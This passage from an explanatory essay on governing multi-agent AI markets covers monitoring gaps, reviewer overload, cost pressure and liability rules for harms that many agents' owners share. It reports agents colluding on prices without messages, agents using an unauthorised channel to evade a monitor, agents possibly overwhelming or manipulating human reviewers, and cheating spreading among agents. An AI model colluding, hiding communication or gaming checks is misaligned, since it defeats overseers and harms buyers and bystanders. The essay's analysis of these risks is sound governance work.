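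Recorded messages may not contain what matters either. The trading programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated learned to hold back without communicating, so a monitor would have found no messages to read. The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident used a channel the company had not authorised, so a graph of approved channels would have shown 1,200 agents with no connections. If a single company could miss this among its own agents, there is no obvious reason to expect that hundreds of owners in a market would notice it.

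The paper itself identifies three further weaknesses, one of which is leakage. A market of agents is valuable because it can affect the world, but every channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. A fully sealed market would be safe but nearly worthless, so its operators would be under constant pressure to open more channels.

Human reviewers may also be unable to keep up. If 10 million agents each took five consequential actions a day, and each action took 30 seconds to review, the work would require about 52,000 full-time reviewers. Personal agents such as Muse spread this work by asking each user to approve their own agent's actions, but no user can see that a thousand other people have just approved the same thing. A capable group of agents might also deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its reviewers.

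The third is cost pressure. Safety checks take computing power and time, so a careful agent might charge 6 cents for a job that a careless one does for 5. Buyers who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper one, and careful owners will lose business. The paper proposes safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. Certificates should help when a bad agent would hurt the buyer, such as by losing the buyer's files. When the agent would hurt strangers instead, the buyer has no reason to pay the extra cent unless the law or the market makes the buyer or the agent's owner pay for the harm.

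All four layers also need somebody to run the directory, set the fees and order the halts. In effect, the plan gives an ownerless network an operator. That is why it could work, but whoever took control of the operator could switch off the safeguards or use them against competitors. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not solve it.

#### Agents are already outside

The larger practical problem is that nobody has built such a market, and agents already work on the open internet. Muse and Dots use ordinary websites, email and payment cards. Their owners don't need to enter a sandbox with fees and inspections. An agent that logs in with a person's password may also look like that person.

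Parts of the plan could still spread without a single market. Banks, cloud companies and large websites could each refuse agents that don't identify themselves, much as browsers warn people about websites without a valid security certificate. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues for building shared systems of this kind outside the agents, to trace actions to the people behind them and to detect and repair harm. Banks have their own reason to join, because they want to know who will cover a fraudulent payment. But an agent that only posts messages or searches for weaknesses in software may never use a service that requires it to identify itself.

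### A hundred owners and one harm

Even after the owners are identified, someone must still decide how much each should pay. Suppose a hospital's booking website fails when it receives more than 1,000 requests a second. One morning 100 agents, each with a different owner, look for the same scarce appointments, and each sends 20 requests a second. The site fails, and the hospital loses $1 million.

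Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. Here the answer protects everybody. Without any one agent, the site would still have received 1,980 requests a second and failed, so each owner can truthfully say that their agent made no difference. Courts have met this problem before, for example when several factories pollute one river, and lawmakers can choose among several rules:

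| Rule | What an owner might pay | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each owner pays a share | $10,000 | The payment matches the contribution | The hospital has to find and sue 100 owners |
| Any owner can be made to pay for everything | Up to $1 million, with a right to recover money from the others | The hospital needs to find only one owner who can pay | A minor contributor may bear most of the loss |
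| Compulsory insurance | A regular premium | The hospital gets paid without proving who did what | Owners may grow careless unless riskier agents cost more to insure |
| The operator of a shared system pays | Nothing directly | One party can see the whole pattern and stop it | There may be no operator |

The EU's revised product liability directive, which is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. But it protects only individuals who suffer injury, property damage or data loss, so it would not help the hospital recover lost income.

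Tomašev and colleagues find a more general model in company law. A company can be liable as a single entity, so a victim doesn't have to work out which employee made the decisive mistake. They suggest that the law could treat a group of agents similarly. This could work for a group that somebody has registered, but a patchwork that formed by itself has no registered name, directors or assets, so a victim who won a judgment against it would collect nothing. Bonds and compulsory insurance would supply the money, but only for agents whose owners had joined the scheme before the harm occurred.

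The right rule may also depend on how the group failed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in one another's way. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or bystanders. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Owners profit from collusion, so a court can order them to give up the gains even if nobody planned it. The agents at the hospital miscoordinated. Nobody profited, and no owner did anything that would have been wrong on its own, so insurance or a rule that agents must limit their requests fits better than trying to find a guilty owner.

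In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through a shared record of accepted work. If the agents had belonged to different owners, the first cheater's owner would have deserved some of the blame, but the operator of the record could have prevented most of the later cheating by checking what it accepted. This is a reason to consider making the operator liable, since it would have been best able to prevent the harm.

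The companies that supply the models could also be held answerable. A hundred owners may be using models from only three or four developers, which can see the traffic through their servers and cut off a misbehaving agent within seconds. Holding developers liable for everything their customers do would be excessive, since an owner chooses the task and the permissions. A narrower duty to keep logs and act on credible warnings would use their ability to monitor and stop agents without excusing the owners. It would not cover agents that run open-weight models on their owners' machines.
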